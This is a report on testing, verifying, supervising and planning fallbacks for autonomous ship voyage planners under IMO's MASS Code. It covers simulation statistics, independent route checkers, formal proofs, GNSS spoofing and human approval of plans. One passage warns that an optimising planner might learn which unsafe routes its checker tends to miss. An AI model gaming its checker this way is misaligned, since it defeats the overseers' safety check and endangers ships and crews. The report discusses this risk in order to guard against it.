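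In 2022, Torben and colleagues combined such scores with a statistical model in *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*. A Gaussian process uses completed tests to predict the score of an untested scenario and the uncertainty of that prediction. The software then chooses a test where the score may be low or the uncertainty is high. An invented example shows how this could work for a planner:

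| Untested scenario | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Score minus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half load, high water | 1.6 m | 0.1 m | 1.4 m |
| Full load, high water | 0.5 m | 0.1 m | 0.3 m |
| Half load, strong headwind | 1.2 m | 0.8 m | −0.4 m |

The software would test the headwind scenario next, even though its predicted score is higher than the fully loaded ship's. Few earlier tests resemble it, so a failure is still plausible. The search ends when it finds a failure or when the cautious estimate is high enough across the whole scenario space.

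This works best when similar scenarios have similar scores, which is not always true of planners. In the earlier grid example, the planner switches from a route along the edge of the bank to one straight across it at a fuel weight of about 2.4. Good scores at 2.0 and 2.3 could lead the model to predict a good score at 2.5 with high confidence, even though the ship would cross the bank. Testers should look for where the planner changes its route and test on both sides of each change.

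Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to control the test conditions. It rewards the learning algorithm for finding failures that are likely to occur, which steers it away from improbable conditions such as a freak storm. Researchers applied the method to aircraft collision avoidance before others adapted it for ships. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) cites this work. Co-simulation runs several simulators together, for example one for the hull and another for the engine. The "black-box" approach matters for flag states because a supplier may refuse to show them its code.

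*Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025) uses search to generate waypoints that should force the vessel's software to adapt. Developers can also train a planner on the failures that a search finds, as in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*.

Most of these studies test how a vessel follows a route or avoids traffic. For a berth-to-berth planner, the search would also need to vary chart updates, tides, loading records and the order in which messages arrive. The search deliberately targets conditions likely to cause failures, so 40 failures in 1,000 tests would not mean that 4% of real plans are unsafe. Estimating the real failure rate requires a separate set of tests that represents ordinary use.

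### How many clean tests are enough?

If software fails with probability p in each independent test, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. For small p, this gives the 3/n formula used earlier for groundings:

upper bound = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Showing that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁵ per encounter therefore takes about 300,000 encounters without a failure. The table compares collecting them with a fleet of 50 ships that each have 2,000 encounters a year and with 100 computers that each simulate one encounter a minute.

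| Failure rate to rule out | Clean encounters needed | Time for the fleet | Time in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 300 | 1 day | 3 minutes |
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 11 days | 30 minutes |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 3 years | 2 days |

Even 10⁻⁵ is not an especially strict target. At that rate, this fleet's 100,000 encounters a year would still result in about one failure, although not every failure would cause an accident.

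A single failure raises the number of encounters needed to about 474,000. If the developer fixes the fault, strictly speaking the count should start again, because the earlier tests used different software. Three years at sea could easily cover a dozen software versions.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and representative. If a developer makes 300 small variations of each of 1,000 encounters, the results may provide little more evidence than 1,000 independent tests, which would give an upper bound of 0.3%. Tests of rare conditions should be counted separately. If a planner completes 10,000 test voyages without a failure, but only 100 of them cross a tidal bar, the overall bound is 0.03%, while the bound for tidal bars is 3%. A company whose ships cross a bar every day should use the 3% bound.

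### What full-scale tests add

Simulation is the only practical way to run hundreds of thousands of tests, but under annex 1 of the Code it "should not replace full-scale testing". At sea, 100 encounters without a failure can only show that the failure rate is below about 3%, so sea trials are much more useful for checking the simulator. Engineers can repeat the same manoeuvres at sea and in simulation, and compare turning circles, squat, sensor errors and delays. If the simulated ship turns in 0.4 nautical miles and the real one needs 0.5, the simulator needs correcting before anyone relies on its 300,000 results.

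Researchers can also test software on model ships as an intermediate step. *Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin* (2025) describes a facility where the same hardware and software support simulations and trials with scale models. One team used it to test automatic docking on a model vessel. Basin trials can reveal delays and control errors, but they provide little evidence about chart data or the behaviour of other crews.

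The amount of checking the simulator needs depends on its purpose. In its guidance notes on simulations and digital twins, ABS (2024) matches the amount of verification and validation to the risk of the application. A fairly rough simulator can help a designer compare two screen layouts, but one that supplies the main evidence for sailing without a watchkeeper needs much more scrutiny.

The verification and validation plan in annex 1 should set out this work before testing starts. It should include high-risk functions, boundary conditions, system faults, fallback states, "incorrect and unexpected inputs", and the order and timing of inputs. For a planner, testers could deliver a chart update halfway through a calculation, or change the draught after the checker has passed the plan. Remote operators should also take part in realistic validation, because they may misunderstand a plan that the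 developers find clear.

### A complex planner with a simple checker

A developer can reduce the amount of testing by pairing a complex planner with a much simpler checker. The planner may use machine learning and millions of calculations to choose a good route. The checker only tests whether the route meets fixed limits, using a corridor check like the one described earlier. If the route fails, the planner generates another or the ship keeps its last approved plan, if that plan is still safe.

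Suppose the planner produces an unsafe plan once in 100 voyages, and the checker misses one unsafe plan in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, an unsafe plan gets through once in 100,000 voyages:

0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵

By the 3/n rule, about 300 plans, all safe, would support a failure rate of 10⁻² for the planner, and about 3,000 unsafe plans, all rejected, would support 10⁻³ for the checker. Showing the combined rate of 10⁻⁵ directly would take 300,000 tests. The smaller number is enough only if the unsafe plans resemble the planner's real mistakes and the planner and checker fail independently.

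Now suppose one in ten of the planner's unsafe plans comes from an error in data that the checker also uses. The checker will miss all of those plans, so at least one unsafe plan in 1,000 voyages gets through (0.01 × 0.1). That is 100 times worse than the earlier figure, and better checking code would not help. The two programs can share errors in several ways:

| What they share | Error that both could miss | Way to separate them |
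|---|---|---|
| Depth grid | A rock lost inside a cell | The checker reads the original ENC |
| Draught | A ballast draught used for a loaded ship | The checker uses loading records or hull sensors |
| Software library | Tide times in the wrong time zone | The checker uses different tide software |
| Specification | No allowance for squat | Navigators outside the planner's team write the checker's limits |
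| Seabed survey | An uncharted rock | A new survey or a larger safety margin |

Separate computers solve only part of the problem. In an example from Kvinnesland and colleagues, engineers separate two systems so that errors cannot spread between them through memory, processor time or shared inputs and outputs. Two computers separated this way could still load the same wrong draught from two copies of one file.

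A check of charted depths cannot be completely independent, because every official chart of an area may rely on the same survey. A second chart supplier would not help if both suppliers start from the same soundings. The safety margin therefore has to cover the uncertainty in the survey.

Repeated attempts by the planner also make it more likely that an unsafe route will pass the checker. If the checker wrongly passes one unsafe route in 1,000 and the planner submits 1,000 unsafe routes, there is about a 63% chance that at least one gets through, assuming independent errors. The risk could be even higher if an optimiser learns which kinds of unsafe route the checker tends to miss. The system should therefore limit the number of attempts, record every rejection and request human help if none of the routes pass. The developer should also keep the checker's results out of the planner's training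 data, or retest the planner and checker together after training.

### Proving that the checker's code is correct

A route checker may be simple enough for developers to prove that its code is correct. They write a specification in a formal language and construct a mathematical proof that the program meets it. A small program called a proof checker then checks every step of the proof. A useful specification might require that the program passes a leg only if every charted depth in the corridor leaves the required clearance at every permitted arrival time. A valid proof would cover every route, including those that no tester thought of.

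Until recently, such proofs took experts years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project by the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem. Anthropic's AI model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had escaped detection for years. A proof about compiled code covers the instructions the computer will run, so compilation cannot introduce an error afterwards.

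According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs are limited to 239 entry points that test programs use to feed data into the libraries, with inputs under 64 MB and a modelled computing environment. Within those limits, they show that the programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. Such a proof would be valuable for the part of a route checker that reads chart files, because a damaged file should not crash the checker. But a checker could meet this standard and still approve a route across dry land, so it also needs a proof that its answers are right.

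People do not have to trust an AI to use the proofs it writes. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) points out that a proof checker will reject a faulty proof and the model will have to try again. He would prefer AI-generated code with a proof to handwritten code without one.

People still have to get the specification right. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. For example, if the software and the specification both leave out an allowance for squat, a proof would not reveal the omission. An experienced navigator should therefore review the specification in plain language, but does not need to read the proof.

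Proving a similar property for the whole planner would be much harder, because someone would have to define a good voyage plan in full, including sensible room for traffic and useful contingencies. For now, developers will probably gain more from proving the checker correct, especially if they update the planner often.

### Planners that learn from data

Showing that a learned planner is safe requires evidence about its data and training as well as its code. DNV-RP-0671, DNV's 2023 recommended practice, covers the assurance of AI-enabled systems. Its focus on systems suits voyage planning, because a model's safety depends on the sensors, checker and people around it. An error rate that would be unacceptable in a planner that controls the ship directly might be tolerable in one whose plans must pass a strong checker.

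The Code requires an autonomous system to detect whether it is operating within its ODD. For a learned planner, the ODD should include the limits of its training data. A planner trained in the Baltic, where tides are tiny, has not learned to handle the Bristol Channel, where the tidal range can exceed 12 m. A simple check can reject a voyage if its predicted tidal range falls outside the range in the training data. Unusual combinations of conditions are harder to detect. For example, the training data may include strong currents, narrow channels and deeply loaded ships, but never all three together.

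Developers should therefore report results for each type of voyage and for important combinations, not only an overall score. They should also state how many tests lie behind each figure. "No failures" in 20 narrow channels gives an upper bound of about 14%, which would not justify letting the planner work there without a strong checker. (The 3/n approximation gives 15% because it is slightly too cautious for such a small sample.)

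### Keeping the evidence valid after an update

The survey and approval rules described earlier govern when an update needs another assessment. How much work that involves depends on which evidence the update has affected:

| Change | Evidence that can usually stay | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| New fuel weight or retrained planner | Proof of the checker's code | Simulation results for the planner |
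| New checker code | Results for the planner alone | The proof, and tests with unsafe routes |
| New chart format | Sea trials of turning and stopping | Tests and proofs of the code that reads charts |
| New source of draught data | Proof of the checker's calculation | Hazard analysis, and tests with wrong values |

A separate checker is especially useful if a company retrains its planner every month, because the company does not have to prove the checker again each time. But the retrained planner may make different mistakes, so the company still has to test whether the checker catches them.

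One efficient test is to give the old and new planners the same 10,000 voyages. If their plans differ on 200, navigators can concentrate on those. The company can reuse its earlier results for the identical plans as long as the charts, the ship's data and the limits have not changed. It should also add some new voyages each time.

The table of approval documents in annex 1 of IMO's guidance marks the risk assessment and the division of tasks for updating when the approved concept changes during operation, but not the verification and validation plan or the test reports. Additional surveys may still require new tests, but the applicant and flag state should agree in advance to close this small gap by keeping the plan and reports current.

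### A safety case and its weakest link

A safety case brings the evidence together in one argument. *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design* (Glomsrud et al., 2024) builds such an argument for an autonomous ferry's collision avoidance. In contract-based design, each part of the system has a contract that states what the part assumes and guarantees. Simulation can then test whether the part meets its contract.

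For a voyage planner, the checker's contract might guarantee enough water on every leg, assuming that the draught figure is accurate to within 0.1 m. Some other part of the system then has to guarantee that accuracy, or the safety argument has a gap, however good the checker is.

Suppose the small cargo ship's owner wants to show that the planner and checker will not send the ship into water that is too shallow. A short version of the safety case could look like this:

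| Claim | Main evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The team has found the important hazards | STPA or RBAT, with experienced navigators taking part | An interaction that nobody thought of |
| The planner rarely proposes an unsafe route | Random tests and adaptive searches in simulation | Voyages unlike those in the tests |
| The simulator behaves like the ship | Comparison with sea trials | Weather or loading that the trials did not include |
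| The checker rejects unsafe routes if its inputs are correct | Machine-checked proof and tests with bad routes | An incomplete specification |
| **Weakest link:** the draught, charts and tides are accurate enough | Separate draught readings, update records and survey quality data | An error that reaches both the planner and the checker |

The claim about inputs is the weakest because the proof and most of the simulated voyages assume it is true. Another 300,000 simulated voyages would not strengthen it. The owner would do better to spend the money on a second way of measuring the draught or a new survey of the shallowest leg.

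## What keeps a plan safe after departure?

A voyage plan is safe only while its assumptions hold. A master may approve a plan at noon that relies on a forecast, a timetable and a working radar, and all three may have failed by midnight. The ship then has to detect the problem and operate safely until it has a plan that fits the new conditions.

### Which assumptions can fail

| Change | How the ship can detect it | Assumption it breaks |
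|---|---|---|
| Worse weather | New forecasts, wind and motion sensors | The ship can keep its planned speed, and waves will not use up the clearance |
| New navigational warning | Software tests each warning against the rest of the route | The plan allows for every known hazard |
| Delay | Software compares the predicted arrival with the safe tide times | The ship will cross shallow water at the right tide |
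| Equipment fault | Self-tests and disagreement between sensors | The ship can steer, stop and keep a lookout as well as it could at approval |
| False position | Comparison with radar, depth and inertial sensors | The ship is where its display shows it |
| Lost communications | Late or missing messages | A person ashore can watch and intervene |

Detecting a problem with the plan early leaves more options for dealing with it. Suppose that at 08:00 a ship is 60 nautical miles from a bar that it must cross by 13:30. At 12 knots it would arrive at 13:00, but a headwind has cut its speed to 10.5 knots, so it will arrive at 13:43. Software that recalculates arrival times can show the delay at 08:00, when the ship can still speed up, wait in deep water or head for another port. If the software only monitors the depth under the keel, it won't detect the problem until the ship reaches the bar.

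The changes also affect each other. Under the MASS Code, the ship's stability system should measure its motions, raise an alert if they exceed set limits, and be able to suggest a new course or speed. Slowing down may bring the motions back within limits but make the ship miss its tide.

### From the operational envelope to the fallback state

The Code deals with such changes by setting limits in advance. The operational envelope describes what the whole ship can do safely, including where it may sail and in what weather, traffic and radio coverage. IMO suggests the envelope could also cap the number of ships within six nautical miles. Each autonomous system also has its own ODD.

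| State | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Degraded state | A system has left its ODD, for example, but the whole ship is still within its operational envelope |
| Fallback state | The ship cannot stay within its envelope and enters a state defined in advance |
| Unsafe state | Because of a fault, for example, a system is outside the envelope but not in a fallback state |
| Contingency plan | The ship has gone beyond what its predefined fallback states cover |

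A ship in a degraded state is still in "normal operation" under the Code because it has not left its envelope. The chapter on system design confusingly uses "fallback state" for any reduced performance after a failure. Applicants should follow the formal definition, because calling every minor fault a fallback would make the term useless to the person receiving the alerts.

The applicant must define how the ship enters each fallback state, stays safe in it and recovers from it, and be able to test all of this. The record attached to the ship's certificate lists the entry conditions, the response, and the order in which to use the fallbacks if there are several.

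### One ship and a failed radar

Suppose the small cargo ship sails its coastal leg with nobody on board and its master in a ROC. In this invented example, the ship's envelope allows 12 knots with a working radar. Without radar, the ship may continue on cameras and AIS at up to 8 knots if visibility is at least 3 miles.

| Time | Event | State | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The ship passes waypoint A | Normal operation | It follows the plan at 12 knots |
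| 10:10 | The radar fails | Degraded | It alerts the master and slows to 8 knots |
| 10:40 | Fog cuts visibility to 1 mile | Fallback | It alerts the master again and heads slowly for a waiting area a mile to the north |
| 10:45 | The engine stops | Unsafe until the anchor holds | It raises an alarm and starts the contingency plan, which is to anchor and call a tug |

It took both the radar failure and the fog to push the ship out of its envelope. If the envelope had no limits for sailing without radar, the ANS would have no basis at 10:10 for choosing between carrying on and stopping.

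Slowing to 8 knots also delays every later leg, so the checker should retest the rest of the voyage whenever the ship enters a degraded state.

### How far the ship may deviate

Under paragraph 16.4.4 of the Code, the ANS should keep the ship within predefined limits, continuously compare its progress with the plan, and alert the master if it has to deviate. (Whether the master must then approve a new plan is a separate question, discussed earlier.)

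The paragraph gives no figures, so the applicant can set limits that suit each leg. On the coastal leg, a limit of 185 m makes sense to the south, where the bank is, but the ship could safely deviate much farther to the north. A sideways limit will not detect a late arrival or a loss of clearance, so the plan also needs limits on time, speed and depth.

Paragraph 16.4.4 also does not specify how early the alert must come or what the ship should do if the master does not answer. Mariners already mark abort points, the last places where a ship can turn back before a narrow passage. The ANS could raise the alert well before the next abort point and start the fallback there if the master has not replied.

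### False positions and the MSC Antonia

All of these limits depend on knowing the ship's position. Most ships get it from global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS. Jamming blocks the satellite signals, while spoofing replaces them with false ones.

Slow spoofing can defeat the cross-track alarm. If false signals shift the ship's apparent position north at half a knot, the ANS steers south to bring the ship back to the line. After about 36 minutes, the ship reaches the 10 m contour, 560 m south of its route. The display still shows it on the line, so the alarm, set at 185 m, doesn't sound.

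On 10 May 2025, the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near the Eliza Shoals, off Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, while sailing from Sudan. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* reports that the ship had deviated from its intended course and that nobody was hurt. Its AIS positions had jumped before the grounding, at one point to about 80 km inland, according to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025). Schuler (2025), in *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*, reports that a ship-tracking company concluded that fake signals had given the crew inaccurate positions.

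Interference is a likely cause, but AIS data show only what the ship broadcast, not what the officers saw on the bridge or whether they checked the position by radar. An 80 km jump in position is also easy to notice, so it cannot by itself explain why the ship kept going towards a shoal.

Eleven days later, EUNAVFOR ASPIDES, the EU's naval operation in the Red Sea, issued a warning about the waters between Port Sudan and Jeddah. Its *Informational Message to the Shipping Industry* (2025) recommended that mariners consider "traditional, non-electronic means of positioning". MSCIO (2025), the EU's maritime security centre for the region, reported that interference could last for hours. A crew can follow the ASPIDES advice by taking bearings on landmarks, but an uncrewed ship needs equipment that can do the same job.

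On 1 October 2026, Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency warned of a marked increase in interference, particularly in the Black Sea, the Baltic, the Gulf region and parts of East Asia. Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026) also cites the Royal Institute of Navigation, which linked at least two collisions and groundings in 2025 to interference and said it affected hundreds of vessels a day. Later in October, RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) publicised research by Georgia Tech. RNTF campaigns for backups to GPS, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the problem, but the British warning is consistent with its report.

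GPS interference also occurs far from war zones. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes how the crews of seven ships made radio calls late on 29 January as they approached the port of Long Beach.

Interference often recurs in the same waters, so a planner can treat known hot spots much like charted hazards. It could keep the ship farther from shoals there, or enter those waters only if the ship has another reliable way to fix its position.

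### Checking a position without satellites

The golden rule in The Navigator's *Take 10 #40* (2025), a guide for mariners, is never to trust a single positioning system. An ANS can apply this rule with three kinds of sensor.

Radar measures the range and bearing of a charted object, such as a headland, and software compares them with the values expected from the ship's satellite position. IMO's radar standards allow a range error of 30 m or 1% of the range scale, whichever is greater, and a bearing error of 1 degree. For a headland 4 miles away on the 6-mile scale, those errors are about 110 m in range and 130 m in bearing. An alarm set at a disagreement of 250 m should therefore give few false alerts. In the slow spoofing example, it would sound after about 16 minutes, 20 minutes before the ship reached the contour. Out at sea, there may be no charted object within radar range, but there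 are usually fewer shoals.

An echo sounder measures the water below the hull. Software adds the draught, subtracts the tide and compares the result with the chart. On the coastal leg, where the chart shows at least 14 m, a result of 12 m would mean something was wrong, but by then the ship would be close to the bank. Over a flat seabed, the depth could match the chart even if the ship were a mile off course.

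An inertial system uses motion sensors to calculate how far the ship has moved from its last known position. It needs no outside signal, but its errors grow with time. The Honourable Company of Air Pilots' *Safety Briefing Note 18 GNSS Signal Integrity* advises that an aircraft's inertial system stays broadly correct if the crew disconnects it from the flight computer before spoofing begins. A system that keeps accepting satellite corrections can follow the false position. If a ship's inertial system may drift by a mile an hour, comparing it with the satellite position will reveal a false jump of 80 km at once, but not a false shift of half a knot, which is within the system's own error.

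Standards for single sensors do not show how well combined sensors detect spoofing. A flag state should therefore ask for trials that measure the smallest false shift the ship detects, how long detection takes and how often the alarm is wrong.

The trials should include everything that depends on satellite signals. According to Yachting Monthly, a 2025 survey by the Royal Institute of Navigation showed that distress communications and other mandatory equipment rely on satellite positioning and timing. One spoofing attack could therefore corrupt the ship's own position, the AIS positions of ships nearby and the location in a distress call.

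A backup positioning system based on transmitters ashore would help. DNV's *The IMO sub-committee on navigation, communications, search and rescue (NCSR 13)* describes draft standards for receivers that fix a ship's position from land-based signals. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee is due to consider them this month. The standards cover the receivers on ships, so coastal states would still have to provide the signals.

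The ship also needs a rule for when to trust satellite positioning again. The air pilots' guidance warns that some aircraft equipment may remain unreliable after spoofing stops. *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains that, under EU rules, a fully automated vehicle that has stopped to reduce risk may move again only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone. A similar rule for ships could require the satellite position to agree with radar for, say, 15 minutes before the ship leaves the fallback state.

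### When the link to shore fails

Chapter 17 of the Code covers the connection between the ship and its ROC. The connection should keep its full capacity after any single failure, with further backups if the risk assessment shows they are needed. If capacity still falls, the system should send the most important data first, for example by giving an order to stop the ship priority over live video. It should also protect data from alteration and accept data only from authenticated sources.

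The chapter sets no maximum delay or outage length, but it requires the applicant to set connectivity requirements for each phase of the voyage. At 12 knots, a ship covers about 370 m a minute. A one-minute outage may not matter in the open ocean, but in a narrow channel it could last through a whole turn. The time the ship waits before entering a fallback state should therefore vary by leg.

Once the link is lost, nobody ashore can approve a new route or override the ANS. The ship must therefore store the approved plan and its fallbacks on board, and be able to fix its position, avoid other ships and choose a fallback by itself. The Code requires machinery that can tolerate a lost connection, and anchors that can be released "autonomously or remotely" in a fallback state. A remote release meets this wording but doesn't work without a link, so a ship with nobody on board needs an autonomous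 one.

A working link can be more dangerous than a broken one if an intruder controls the ROC. The Code calls for a separate way to cut off a compromised centre. The ship should then enter a fallback state or be controlled from another location. If one centre runs five ships, all five may need their fallbacks at once, so they should not all depend on the same small anchorage.

### A fallback for every leg

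Self-driving cars have a simpler default than ships, which is to stop. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes an industry standard that defines a car's minimal risk condition as "stable, stopped". According to the article, stopping is not always safe even for cars. A ship that stops its engine will still drift with the wind and current.

| Fallback | What it requires | Where it is dangerous |
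|---|---|---|
| Stop the engine and drift | Open water downwind and down-current | Narrow channels, near a shore or shoal |
| Hold position | Thrusters, power and a correct position | Strong wind, near a burning ship, during spoofing |
| Anchor | Suitable depth, good holding ground and time to slow down | Deep water, traffic lanes, over cables, on an exposed coast in a storm |
| Continue slowly | Steering, propulsion and a reliable lookout | Confined or crowded water, or towards a new hazard |

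Recent incidents on conventional ships illustrate these dangers. In 2025, a loaded ore carrier came within inches of grounding in a busy Australian channel after its engine shut down (The Maritime Executive, *ATSB Finding of a Faulty Switch Causing Engine Shutdown Changes Operations*). Staying put is no safer on an exposed coast. In July 2026, monsoon weather drove three detained tankers towards the Indian shore, and the coast guard had to mount a rescue (The Maritime Executive, *Three Iran-Linked Tankers Detained in India Driven Toward Shore in Monsoon*). Carrying on is also risky. In November, a tanker's steering failed in New Orleans just before it turned hard to starboard and struck a moored cruise ship (The Maritime Executive, *NTSB*, 2026).

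Software can help choose a fallback on the spot. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) gave a camera view marked with possible short manoeuvres to a vision-language model, which interprets images and text. The model could choose one or hold position, but could not change the voyage plan. In tests based on 40 harbour scenes, it outperformed simple rules that used only geometry, and in scenes with a fire it took the vessel farther from the fire. The fastest models answered in under 10 seconds and kept most of the slower models' understanding of the scene. The researchers also tested the whole sequence on the water, from the alert to an operator taking over. Their software identified safe water from the camera image, which cannot show a shoal below the surface, so a cargo ship would also have to check each manoeuvre against the chart.

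A fallback has to finish before the ship reaches danger:

detection time + decision time + time to complete the fallback < time to danger

Suppose the small cargo ship's engine fails on the coastal leg, and wind and current carry the ship south at 1 knot. It will reach the 10 m contour in about 18 minutes. If the ANS takes 1 minute to detect the fault, spends 10 minutes trying to restart the engine and needs another 10 to anchor, the anchor will hold about 3 minutes after the ship reaches the contour. Moving the leg half a mile north gives the ship 48 minutes. The ship could also stay on the original leg if the ANS started anchoring as soon as it detected the fault.

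The result of a fallback depends on the leg, so the plan should name one for each leg. This goes further than the Code, which calls for fallbacks by voyage phase. A single phase, such as "coastal passage", may include a sandbank, a traffic lane and a cable area. IMO's guidelines already call for contingency plans to reach deep water or a safe anchorage, and a planner could work these out for each leg.

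Part of such a plan might look like this:

| Leg | First fallback | Second fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Port channel | Continue slowly to a turning basin | Escort tug takes control of the ship |
| Coastal leg near the bank | Head north to the waiting area | Anchor |
| Traffic lane | Continue along the lane and leave at its end | Drift, show the signals for a ship that cannot manoeuvre, and call a tug |
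| Open sea | Slow down and head into the waves | Drift |

The second fallback should not depend on equipment whose failure would disable the first. Before departure, the checker can simulate an engine failure, a steering failure, a false position and a lost link at the worst point on each leg. A 12-leg voyage would require 48 short simulations. The company should also try each type of fallback on the real ship, in good weather and with a crew on board.

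A fallback can become unsafe during the voyage too, for example if other ships fill the anchorage. The ship should keep checking the fallbacks for the legs ahead and alert the master when one is no longer available. Some legs, such as a long narrow channel, may have no fallback that the ship can carry out alone. For these legs, the plan should require an escort tug or a qualified crew on board, and the ship should wait outside until the tug or crew is in place.

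## Where is human supervision still necessary, and does it work?

The MASS Code requires a person to be in charge even on legs where the ship has a workable fallback. People have to approve the voyage plan before the ship uses it and supervise the ship as it follows the plan. Someone who is good at reviewing plans may still be slow to take control of the ship, so an experiment on one task is weak evidence about the other.

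### What the MASS Code requires of people

Under paragraph 8.7 of IMO's Code, the crew and remote operators who manage the ship should be able to interpret what its systems report, supervise the systems, verify their decisions "as appropriate", and override them if necessary. Because operating a ship without any human interaction "has limitations", these people should "always be able and prepared to take over" from autonomous functions. They should also have ample time and enough information to understand the situation before taking over.

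These provisions could lead to quite different staffing. An operator who must always be prepared should probably be sitting at the controls, while one who will have ample time could be asleep in a cabin. The Code does not specify a take-over time in minutes, so the applicant has to set one for each part of the voyage and show that people can meet it.

Under chapter 14, a human master is responsible for the ship at all times, however much of the work is autonomous. Masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one can be responsible at a time. The master may work in a ROC, but should be on board if anyone else is. A new master needs enough time to become familiar with the ship and its situation before taking command. Remote operators need qualifications at least equal to those that the STCW Convention, the international treaty on seafarers' training, requires for the same duties at sea.

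Read literally, the rule about persons on board would not let a master stay ashore once a pilot or repair technician had boarded a ship with no one else on board. A ship with its master ashore would also break the rule as soon as it picked up survivors from a lifeboat. The Code's chapter on search and rescue provides for survivors on such a ship to communicate with the ROC, so the rule probably does not cover them, but chapter 14 has no exception.

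Chapter 14 also sets no limit on how many ships one person may supervise. The Code provides for screens that show alerts from several ships, and under it, adding a second ship to a ROC approved for one may require a review of the approval. The limit therefore depends on evidence about how many ships an operator can handle.

### What a master can catch in a finished plan

At one minute per leg, a 60-leg plan takes an hour to review, so a master who approves it in five minutes has spent an average of five seconds on each leg. Few masters will have a spare hour for every revision, so they should use the time they have to look for faults that software is bad at finding.

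Local knowledge is the clearest example of why human supervision is still necessary. *Autonomy aweigh* (Zoubir, Gruner and colleagues, 2025) tested a route-planning aid with 20 experienced seafarers in a bridge simulator and 48 online. Each planned three voyages of two to five days, using as little fuel as possible. One suggested route went through the Strait of Messina, but the aid did not account for the ship needing a pilot there. A depth check would have passed that route. In interviews, 12 of the 20 simulator participants said they were concerned that the aid might suggest routes they would never sail, which could be dangerous with a less experienced officer.

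A master can also notice a wrong draught, as in the earlier example, or a timetable that leaves no allowance for a port where ships are always delayed, but even a careful check of the plan will not reveal an uncharted rock.

Reviewers also miss errors that they could have found. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking, even when other information contradicts it. Much of the evidence comes from aviation. *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface* (Arholm, 2019), a master's thesis, describes a 1999 experiment with a simulated flight task. Participants trained not to trust the automated aid completely still followed it when it failed, and they did worse overall than people with no aid. In a 1994 experiment, pilots showed more of this bias than students on a task unrelated to flying. Long experience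 may therefore not protect a ship's master from this bias.

People can also trust software too little. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) describes an earlier study in which students used an aid to avoid collisions between simulated ships. The aid was right 87% of the time, but the students followed it only 71% of the time. When they followed it, they passed the other ship at more than twice the distance. A master who rejects a sound plan and redraws it by hand could likewise make it worse.

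Bad plans may also be too rare for masters to stay alert to them. In the earlier example, about one plan in 1,000 passes the checker with a fault that comes from shared data. A master who approves 50 plans a year would meet one roughly every 20 years, perhaps once in a career in command, after approving about 1,000 others without finding anything wrong.

A company can test whether its masters are still checking plans by occasionally sending them a faulty one that the ANS cannot execute. Airport X-ray machines do something similar by adding fictitious weapons to the images of real bags. If masters approve 15 of 20 faulty plans, the company should not count their approval as a strong safeguard in its safety case. The test plans should contain faults that a master has a fair chance of noticing on the screen.

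### What the approval screen should show

The draught and the smallest clearance on each leg are a good start. For the small cargo ship, a fuller screen might contain the following:

| Information | Invented example | What it lets the master notice |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin on each leg | Leg 7 has 1.6 m under the keel at 03:40, and the company requires 1.5 m | A short delay on a falling tide would use up the spare 10 cm |
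| Assumptions | Draught 6.8 m, yesterday's 06:00 forecast, no pilot ordered | The forecast is old, and this port requires a pilot |
| Rejected alternatives | A northern route has 2.4 m under the keel but is 9 miles longer | At 12 knots, the deeper route costs only 45 minutes |
| Changes since the last approval | Waypoints 14 to 16 are now 0.4 miles farther south | The new track runs closer to the bank |

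The last row matters most for revised plans, because a master who has already reviewed 60 legs can give three changed waypoints proper attention.

The seafarers in the study by Zoubir and colleagues wanted much of this. Many asked for raw data, such as complete wave heights, so that they could check the suggestions. They would rather have software collect and analyse information and people make the decisions. On a six-point scale where higher scores favour automation, they gave analysis 4.0 and decision-making 2.8.

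Letting seafarers edit the suggested route raised their trust in the aid from about 4.0 to 5.0 out of 7 in the simulator, and from about 4.1 to 4.4 online. But the study measured their opinions of the aid, not how many bad routes they caught. An editing tool could make masters more confident in a plan without improving their judgement of it.

Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested navigators' understanding in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*. They showed 34 navigators 16 traffic situations from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings, with four levels of detail about its decisions and reasoning. More detail improved the navigators' situational awareness, meaning their grasp of what was happening and what would happen next, without adding to their mental workload. But they took longer to understand the planned manoeuvre when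 the screen also showed the reasons for it. This delay matters little when a master has hours to approve a plan, but it could be serious in an emergency.

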